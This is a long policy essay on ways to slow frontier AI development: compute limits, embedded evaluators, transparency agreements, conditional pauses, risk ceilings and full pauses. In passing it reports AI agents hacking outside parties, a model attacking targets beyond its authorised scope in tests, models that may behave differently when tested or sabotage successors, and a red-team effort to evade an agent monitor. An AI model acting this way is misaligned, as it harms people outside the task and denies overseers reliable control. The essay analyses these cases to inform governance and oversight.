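A strict compute limit has medium effectiveness. It could delay the most dangerous stage by a year or more, and the share of compute reserved for safety could make that time useful. It is not rated high because it covers only one country and might have to end when a rival caught up. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days has low effectiveness on its own. The added months would help, but a longer wait could be counterproductive if China kept racing.

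The two limits rank in the opposite order on feasibility. A short waiting period rates medium, since the head of a leading developer has asked for one and companies could keep selling their newest models while they waited. A strict compute limit rates low at present, because it would take away most of the computing power that companies now use to get ahead. Only a handful of developers would need auditors, and measuring how they use their chips is easier than judging how dangerous their models are, but much of the system needed to enforce a limit does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a regulatory plan that OpenAI published in June for leaving most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor organisations for others to develop.

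Legal limits would also be hard to pass. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) argues that campaigners who want a substantial slowdown within a year should concentrate on the companies and on California. It says that lobbying the federal government would become one of the best approaches only after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), but a federal law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

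## Transparency coordination between companies and between states

A government that wants to limit its own developers needs to know how close its foreign rivals are to building superintelligence, and a company deciding whether to slow down needs to know the same about its competitors. Transparency coordination is meant to give them this information without requiring anyone to stop development.

### What to share, and how it could slow anyone down

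Companies and states could share four main kinds of information: incidents, such as an agent escaping from a test environment; the results of tests for dangerous capabilities; how much compute they hold; and what they plan to train next. They could give it to each other, to a government, to the public, or to an outsider who reads the details and publishes only conclusions. An outsider is legally safer for companies, because competitors who exchange their plans directly may be accused of colluding.

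Sharing information could restrain even a developer that has made no commitments, most directly by giving early warning. In September, Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons for slowing down, and urged every frontier developer to act as if its own agents had carried it out. According to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that their models had hacked outsiders. Both companies responded by briefly pausing training on new models, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards.

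States can also use shared information in place of worst-case guesses. In the Roussel model, with catastrophe three times as bad as winning is good, a state should pause if it thinks an equal rival is at least 48% likely to pause. Suppose its estimate starts at 40%, and the rival then shares computing records that would expose a secret race half the time. If the records show nothing suspicious, the estimate rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 57%. That is above the threshold, so the state should pause even though the records would miss half of all cheating.

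Published findings can bring pressure from customers, staff and legislators. Sharing them also helps prepare for stricter agreements, since governments cannot limit compute or capabilities until they can measure them.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging its successor. Safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not cover, and models may behave differently when they notice they are being tested. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development,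 so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and talk to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In Amodei's plan, they check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment throughout training. He considers them essential for verifying any promise to slow down.

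Anthropic has moved fastest. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, it can make METR remove sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

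Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in METR's November assessment. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. The terms were looser in a trial in early 2026, when four companies shared internal models and data for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any company could withdraw partway through for any reason, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

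Another concern is whether Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is independent. In September, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, though it admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Its own criteria, published a month after it chose Accenture, include financial and operational independence. Accenture could probably do without the fees, but it has a business relationship with Anthropic to protect.

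OpenAI has been more cautious. Altman promised "employee level" access on the same day that Amodei made his commitment. In November the company announced a trial with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Their access is limited to agreed areas, but they are allowed to explain those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower project, a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment.

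Safety researchers told NPR that this fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he praises the choice of organisations and is glad that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

### How evaluators differ from bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks a supervisor's independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access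 at any time.

The objection about authority is the most serious. A bank in the United States cannot refuse to let its supervisors in, and they can order it to change its conduct. Fees from national banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises them, but the payment matters less because a bank cannot switch to a friendlier agency simply by cancelling a contract. METR does have the advantage of publishing its findings, whereas bank supervisors usually keep theirs confidential.

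Even supervisors with legal authority can fail to get problems fixed, and an evaluator who can only publish findings has less power than they do. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

Evaluators also need something definite to check. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make precise claims about risk and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might seize control. Cotra wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that other researchers can develop such methods. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that companies make specific safety claims, which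 evaluators then try to confirm or disprove. The two proposals are compatible, but Cotra's depends on companies releasing the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted in November.

Evaluators have already found problems that a company could fix. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. Such work makes development safer, but there is less evidence that it slows development. METR's November review may have encouraged Anthropic to admit that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, but the research continued.

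### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page accord that could have made outside evaluation normal across the industry. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should have under the accord:

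1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

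The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them without waiting for legislation.

The accord is not legally binding and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that signed the accord and then ignored it would risk embarrassment, and perhaps a claim that it had misled the public.

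The accord is also modest as a transparency measure. Under its four layers, an auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, but need not be shared with the public, a regulator or a competitor. The third layer also leaves open whether the auditor works inside the company or visits once a year. That vagueness has already allowed OpenAI to present its November trial as fulfilling the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. A company can use a weak shared standard to justify doing less than it had promised on its own.

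The accord may still be useful. It commits Meta and xAI, at least publicly, to practices that Anthropic adopted voluntarily, and regular meetings would give the companies somewhere to compare incidents. State laws already require some disclosure, but none requires developers to warn each other.

### The hotline and talks between the United States and China

The United States and China planned a dialogue on AI for September 2026, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in May and before Xi's state visit to the United States later in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. Before the planned dialogue, the Center for American Progress noted a conflicting report that the AI discussion would not take place.

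Expectations were low. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Reuters, cited by the think tank, reported that the US government wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks by AI and suggested that American and Chinese developers "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks.

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that attacked Anthropic by name and that many observers took as Beijing's conditions. The first was to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was for the United States to show that any rules also applied to its own companies, by investigating them, having third parties audit them and publishing how it identified dangerous models. The Center for American Progress considers the second condition easier to meet than it sounds, since state attorneys general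 were already investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require audits from 2028. But the federal government still keeps its testing framework secret, so it could not meet the demand for publication.

The most concrete result was steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei cites the White House fact sheet on Xi's visit and welcomes these steps, along with those to encourage further cooperation. The Center for American Progress had proposed a similar "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. It had also proposed a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a regular working group on pacing, open publication of alignment research and a joint statement by the two presidents.

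A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a call within hours might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. The call would work only if both governments had agreed on what counts as an incident and the company had told Washington quickly. Beijing would also have to answer, and in February 2023 China's defense ministry declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Governments would use the hotline to report failures after they happened, so it would reveal little about how close either country was to superintelligence.

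Chinese officials have increasingly acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI. Xi said at the launch of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization that AI must always remain under human control. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a starker warning in the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

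The essay weakens Bessent's assumption that China would never pause, but an article in a party journal does not commit the government to anything. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many senses. The Center for American Progress gives a plausible reason to take the concern seriously. The party wants above all to stay in power, and may fear a reckless American company more than Chinese developers, which it thinks it can control. If so, China has a selfish reason to want to know how American companies contain their models.

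### When knowing a rival's progress adds to the danger

More information does not always make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is also the chance that its AI is safe. An unsafe AI causes a catastrophe for everyone.

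Suppose two teams each think losing is as bad as catastrophe. If both know that one is ahead by 0.1, the leader can set its care level no higher than 0.1 out of 1, which leaves a 90% chance of catastrophe. If it took more care, the other team could win by taking almost none. If neither knows who is ahead, cutting care slightly raises a team's chance of winning only slightly, so neither has reason to cut so far. Knowing who is ahead makes catastrophe less likely when the lead is 1 or more, because the leader can be fully careful and still win.

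For these two teams, the model gives the chance of catastrophe averaged over all possible leads, assuming capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range shown.

| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues are therefore right that information can increase the risk. But most of the increase in this example comes when a team learns its own capability, which real developers already know. Also learning the rival's capability adds nothing to the risk in the first column and 9 points in the second.

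Hostility between rivals also affects how much care the leader can take. If losing were worth half as much as winning, a leader that was 0.1 ahead could take twice as much care. Sharing news of a close race is therefore most dangerous between bitter rivals, a description that fits the United States and China better than two American companies.

The model also leaves out much of the information that companies and governments would share. It assumes that teams already know exactly how dangerous carelessness is and that they cannot make agreements. A real company may learn from another's incident that its own methods are less safe than it believed. This should make it more careful while telling it little about who is ahead. Test scores, compute holdings and training plans, however, all help a rival estimate the gap. Sharing these without agreeing on any limits could make the parties race harder.

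### When openness exposes military secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) describes a problem that can prevent an agreement even when both sides want one. Each side needs to see enough of the other's activities to be confident that it is complying, but what it sees may also help it to attack. If one side needs more openness than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War. Iraq, for example, had reason to fear that inspections would help the United States choose targets.

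A list of AI data centres would help inspectors, but also anyone planning to bomb or hack the sites. Details of training methods could help a rival catch up. Disclosing total compute would reveal less, but it would still show how much a country could devote to military AI. Companies have a similar problem, which is why Anthropic redacted METR's report. Information could also leak through evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

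Alignment research largely avoids this objection. The Center for American Progress argues that the US and China should both publish it, because nobody gains a lasting advantage from keeping others' models unsafe, and that publishing American research could help even if China did not reciprocate. This argument is persuasive for methods of detecting deception, but less so for alignment research that also makes models more capable. Incident reports are also fairly safe to share if they describe what happened without the technique, though a report of a remarkable hack reveals that somebody has a model capable of it.

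| Information | Reveals who is ahead | Exposes secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A little | Somewhat, if it includes hacking methods |
| Alignment research and test methods | Very little | A little |
| Results of capability tests | Yes | Somewhat |
| Compute holdings | Yes | Yes, especially locations |
| Training plans | Yes | Yes |

The safest information to share is therefore useful mainly for avoiding accidents. To reassure a rival that nobody is racing, a state would have to reveal its compute and training activity, and both objections apply most strongly to this information. A third party or an automated monitor that reported only whether each side was keeping within a limit could reduce the conflict, but the parties would first have to agree on a limit.

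### Where transparency coordination falls on the two scales

Transparency coordination is not very effective on its own. It has exposed weaknesses in monitoring and helped persuade one company to slow down slightly, but a developer can share everything required of it and still build superintelligence. It could contribute much more as part of a pause, particularly in a trust dilemma.

Sharing incidents and safety research between companies is highly feasible, while embedding evaluators with full access is moderately feasible. Anthropic has shown that this access can work, but OpenAI's trial is much more limited, and no law yet guarantees that an evaluator can stay. Between states, a hotline is also moderately feasible, since both governments have reason to want one but have not yet shown that it works in a crisis. Exchanging data on compute and training plans has low feasibility while the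 two countries regard each other as military rivals.

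## Conditional pauses

A conditional pause requires a company to pause development once a specified condition holds, whereas a transparency agreement allows it to continue even after reporting an alarming test result. The condition may be that a dangerous capability has appeared, that nobody has produced a convincing safety case, or that rivals are stopping too.

Evidence about AI is often unclear, and the choice of condition largely determines what happens then.

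| Condition for stopping | Who must produce the evidence | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability appears | Whoever wants development to stop | Development continues |
| No convincing safety case exists | The developer, which wants to continue | Development stops |
| Rivals stop too | Each party, about its own conduct | Development continues |

A pause conditional on rivals stopping too suits governments in a trust dilemma. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report that assumes such a dilemma, in which world leaders would prefer to pause if they were confident either that others were pausing or that they would detect cheating soon enough. But two governments can each sincerely promise to stop if the other does, and still both carry on indefinitely because neither moves first. They also need a common starting date and a way to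 check on each other. Companies have the same problem, and Irving doubts that they would act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

Some promises to pause depend on the company's own judgement. Lifland quotes Amodei as saying that AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders could not tell when Anthropic's view had changed.

### From choosing a test to starting again

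Suppose several governments agree to stop frontier training once any model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Their negotiators first have to choose a test and the score that would trigger the pause. They will probably rely on advice from the AI companies, which know the tests best and would prefer a high threshold.

A threshold can easily be set too close to the danger. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time a model reaches 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scores 169. ptd cites an estimate that AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work would score about 210. Five points used to correspond to one doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete,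 so the commitment would take effect only about one doubling before that milestone. ptd admits that the demand is too weak. A pause with the same threshold would have the same narrow margin.

Company staff, a government institute or an outside evaluator then has to test each new model, including those the company doesn't release. The result depends heavily on the setup. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on a set of puzzle games, it found that the model did much better if it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. OpenAI looked for the missing settings because it wanted a higher score, but a developer facing a pause would have no reason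 to look for them because it would want a low score.

Next, an official or committee has to declare that a model has met the condition. This can take months if experts disagree about what the results mean. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of hacking tests. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Under the governments' agreement, each side of the dispute could have cited one of these findings. A company that judges its own threshold has even more freedom to decide whether it has been met, as Anthropic's changing account of its research threshold showed.

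Once the trigger is met, the companies have to stop the forbidden work, and auditors have to check that they have. A company could continue the work on chips that nobody is watching. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on research depends on verified reports of how companies use their compute. Even waiting periods, which don't mention compute, need these reports. Governments would have to set up this reporting before the trigger was met, or nobody would be able to enforce the pause when it began.

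Someone also has to decide when work may resume. If the company only has to fix the failure that triggered the pause, it may resume within days, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely did after their pauses in July. If it has to show that superintelligence would be safe, the pause could last for decades. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that people would fail to restart for an extremely long time, because they would not forget about something so valuable. That is a good answer to the fear of a permanent halt, but it does less to reassure a government that expects a rival to take advantage of even a one-year delay. Leicht considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position.

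### The 2023 argument for waiting for a trigger

Supporters of conditional pauses made their main arguments in 2023, when campaigners were calling for an immediate halt. One proposal was to ban any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Supporters of a conditional pause replied that pausing later would let safety researchers study more capable models, which they would need to solve the harder problems. They also argued that evidence of danger would build up in the meantime, so the pause would have more support and might last longer.

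They also expected a trigger to be easier to agree on. Most people accept that nobody should build a system known to be very dangerous, and a trigger doesn't require anyone to stop what they are already doing. A compute limit, by contrast, restricts models whether or not they are dangerous. Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit, because better methods produce equally capable models with less compute.

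These supporters conceded that a fixed limit was simpler to explain and harder to game, but they did not expect the leading companies to game a trigger in the short term, because those companies seemed to care about safety. To avoid stopping too late, governments could set the threshold low. One suggestion was to pause once a model could do some of the tasks it would need to copy itself and survive without human help.

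Opponents of conditional pauses had a strong objection. Governments usually take years to negotiate a treaty, so if the danger was only a few years away, they would have to start negotiating before the evidence was clear.

Events since then support part of the argument for a trigger. Several chief executives now publicly favour slowing down, which would have been hard to imagine in 2023. Compute limits are also weak, as the exemption for smaller models in California's SB 27 shows. But supporters were too optimistic about the companies. One reason for trusting them was OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for a team working on how to control superintelligence, but OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. Companies also didn't need to game the tests, because they could rewrite their commitments or meet a threshold that didn't require them to stop.

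### How much warning tests gave in 2026

A trigger works only if a model shows signs of danger early enough for people to act. In 2026, models went from failing some difficult tests to passing them within months.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goals, so a model has to work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports 99.9% for the same model with OpenAI's own setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, again with an adapted setup.

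| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | Under 1% | No score |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

If OpenAI had promised to pause when one of its models scored 80%, the pause would have begun in September under its own setup, but not by the end of November under the standard setup. An agreement that named the test but not the setup would have let OpenAI choose between these results.

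The hacking tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, are closer to a real trigger than puzzle games, which are not dangerous in themselves. Each test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), a newer version of the model also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's only other range at the time, the next month.

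AISI then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed.

| Month in 2026 | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | The Last Ones | A newer Mythos Preview succeeds in 6 of 10 |
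| May | Cooling Tower | The newer Mythos Preview succeeds in 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeed in every completed run |

Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected its hardest test to hold "for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only about ten weeks after Sol's first limited release. A regulator who watched only for success would therefore have had no warning between the two generations.

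These results probably overstate what the models could do to a well-defended company, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Counting partial progress would have given some warning before any model completed the attack. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps without finishing, which would have met a trigger set at half the steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22.

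Even so, models are improving much faster than governments usually act. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, whereas SB 27 would leave 18 months between the start of its compute limit and the first independent checks. Publication can also be slow. AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, almost three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI may have known of them earlier.

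A trigger therefore needs a wide margin, and a wide enough margin would mean pausing immediately. A wide margin also weakens the 2023 argument for a trigger, because pausing earlier gives researchers less time with very capable models and leaves less evidence to persuade sceptics.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the higher of the two danger levels in its 2025 framework, but it released them with safeguards. If a company can end a pause by adding safeguards, the pause lasts only until it adds them.

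### When a model can hide what it can do

Tests also give less warning if a model behaves differently during testing. To catch this, developers use monitors, often other AI models, that review a model's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make this oversight possible and found that many are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that oversight matters more because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

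This makes a reassuring test result less informative. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding something dangerous, and the model then passes every test. Assume that harmless models always pass.

| Share of dangerous models that testing would expose | Chance that this model is dangerous after it passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 96% | 1% |

If monitoring gets worse and the share falls from 90% to 50%, the same clean result leaves more than four times as much risk. A capability trigger would not detect this change, because the model's score would stay below the threshold.

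OpenAI's results illustrate the difficulty. OpenAI's paper *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that the company built after the Hugging Face attack to see whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their instructions. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked targets outside its authorised scope 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That may be a large improvement in behaviour, but a model that recognised the test could also score 0%, so the result is convincing only if the developer can rule that out.

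### A legal ceiling on risk

Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must stop if it cannot convince the assessors. The AI Futures Project proposed a version in August that would apply to everything a frontier developer does, including internal research. Outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that the company's work would cause an irreversible catastrophe over a set period. The government would average their estimates and compare the result with a legal ceiling.

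Whether a company had to act would depend heavily on who chose the assessors. Suppose the ceiling is 1% a month and three assessors with equal weight estimate the risk at 0.5%, 1% and 3%. The average is 1.5%, so the company has to reduce the risk or stop. If the government replaced the most worried assessor with one who estimated 1%, the average would fall to about 0.8% and the company could continue.

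A monthly risk ceiling that sounds low can allow a large risk over a year. At 1% a month, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 12 months is 0.99¹², or about 89%, so the yearly risk is about 11%. If three companies each ran an independent risk of 1% a month, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be about 30%. Keeping one company's yearly risk to 1% would require a monthly ceiling of about 0.08%.

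The AI Futures Project chose a ceiling of 1% a month as an example of what the United States might achieve without China's cooperation. It assumed that American regulation could lower the danger from 75%, the full-speed figure that Gan also used, to about 40% while keeping the country ahead. The project admits that its ceiling is enormously high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk of a catastrophe that could be human extinction is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit.

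A ceiling is attractive because it regulates the danger directly. A compute limit slows safe and unsafe projects alike, whereas a ceiling lets a company go faster when it can show that the work is safe. A ceiling also rewards precautions that a speed limit does not, such as using a method that is ten times less efficient but easier to control, or withdrawing a model caught trying to influence its successor. A company would also need plans for surprises, such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected.

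A ceiling would also slow development mainly in its late stages. Slowing down late helps if rivals do the same, but in Gan's model it was the most dangerous choice when a rival kept racing.

### Why the AI Futures Project would not use safety cases yet

In August the AI Futures Project said a ceiling was its best guess at the ideal system but would take time to prepare. On 30 November it published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), which objects that a rule against deploying dangerous models ignores other dangers. For example, a company with poor security could develop a powerful method and have it stolen without deploying anything. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expected.

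The more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on personal judgement while companies pressed them for approval. Westover expects that they would end up approving work that was still dangerous. Assessors could also favour one company over another. Companies might avoid releasing models or testing them in revealing ways, so the public would know less about what AI could do.

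The criticism about deployment is strongest against a rule that applies only to commercial releases. Amodei's proposed law would also let the government block training and internal use, and the August ceiling would cover a company's whole operation. Neither fully solves the problem of theft, because an estimate of one company's risk over the next few months may leave out what others could do later with methods stolen from it.

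The criticism about evidence is harder to answer. In the earlier example, an assessor could lower a 20% suspicion that a model was dangerous to 1% only if testing exposed 96% of dangerous models, and monitoring is getting weaker. Westover also worries that the rule could stop development for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. This worry and the opposite fear of a rubber stamp could both follow from the lack of an agreed standard, since lenient assessors would approve almost anything and strict ones would approve nothing. Under strict assessors, a law requiring safety cases could amount to an immediate pause.

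Westover would start with simpler rules, such as a six-month waiting period or a cap on research compute, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk and governments seek an international ban. This order is sensible if the simple rules can pass. If they can't, requiring companies to write safety cases could still reveal how weak their evidence is, as long as officials don't treat a completed document as proof of safety.

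### Why it is easier to agree in advance

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what should trigger a pause. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 can sign the agreement expecting an early pause, while someone who expects it in 2060 can sign because they think a pause is far off. A distant trigger may also seem fairer, since nobody knows who will be ahead when a model meets it.

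The same features make the promise easy to break. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gains goodwill worth 15 by signing, would lose 100 by stopping, and sees a 10% chance that the trigger will be met. Its expected loss is 10, so it signs. If the trigger is later met, the company will lose 100 by stopping, and it has already enjoyed much of the goodwill. Unless it would lose more by breaking the promise, it will do better by disputing the test. The leading company will probably have the most to lose, and it is also likely to own the model that met the trigger.

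Westover argues that a company that slows down now is more credible than one that promises to stop later, because it has already made a sacrifice. A future trigger could also surprise governments and leave them too little time to coordinate. An advance agreement would be more useful if it included preparations such as a fixed test setup, auditors already in place, penalties, and a rule that development stops while any dispute is settled. Leicht expects governments to try to control the pace of AI soon, and warns that they will adopt a flawed method if nobody has prepared a workable one.

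### Where conditional pauses fall on the two scales

Conditional pauses have medium effectiveness. A binding pause that covered companies' internal models and began well before the danger point could prevent the most dangerous work, but a model may pass the threshold before anyone notices, and the parties have to stop just when continuing looks most valuable. Companies' current voluntary versions would rate low.

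Feasibility is also medium. A conditional promise is politically easier to obtain than an immediate halt, though a binding one would meet more resistance. A capability trigger is administratively workable if the parties agree on the test and its setup in advance and give an outsider access to internal models. A risk ceiling has low feasibility for now, since a regulator would have to enforce a limit on a risk that nobody can yet measure reliably.

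## Full pauses

A full pause starts on a set date or by a decision, so nobody has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its supporters still have to decide what must stop, for how long, and what would allow work to resume.

### Five proposals

The first prominent call for a pause came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If developers did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No developer paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, four months later.

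In October 2025 the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both the letter and the Statement. The Statement's condition for ending the ban is better than the letter's six-month limit, since six months could pass without anyone learning to control AI. But the Statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or what companies would have to stop doing in the meantime. A developer could endorse it and keep training by arguing that its next model would not be superintelligent.

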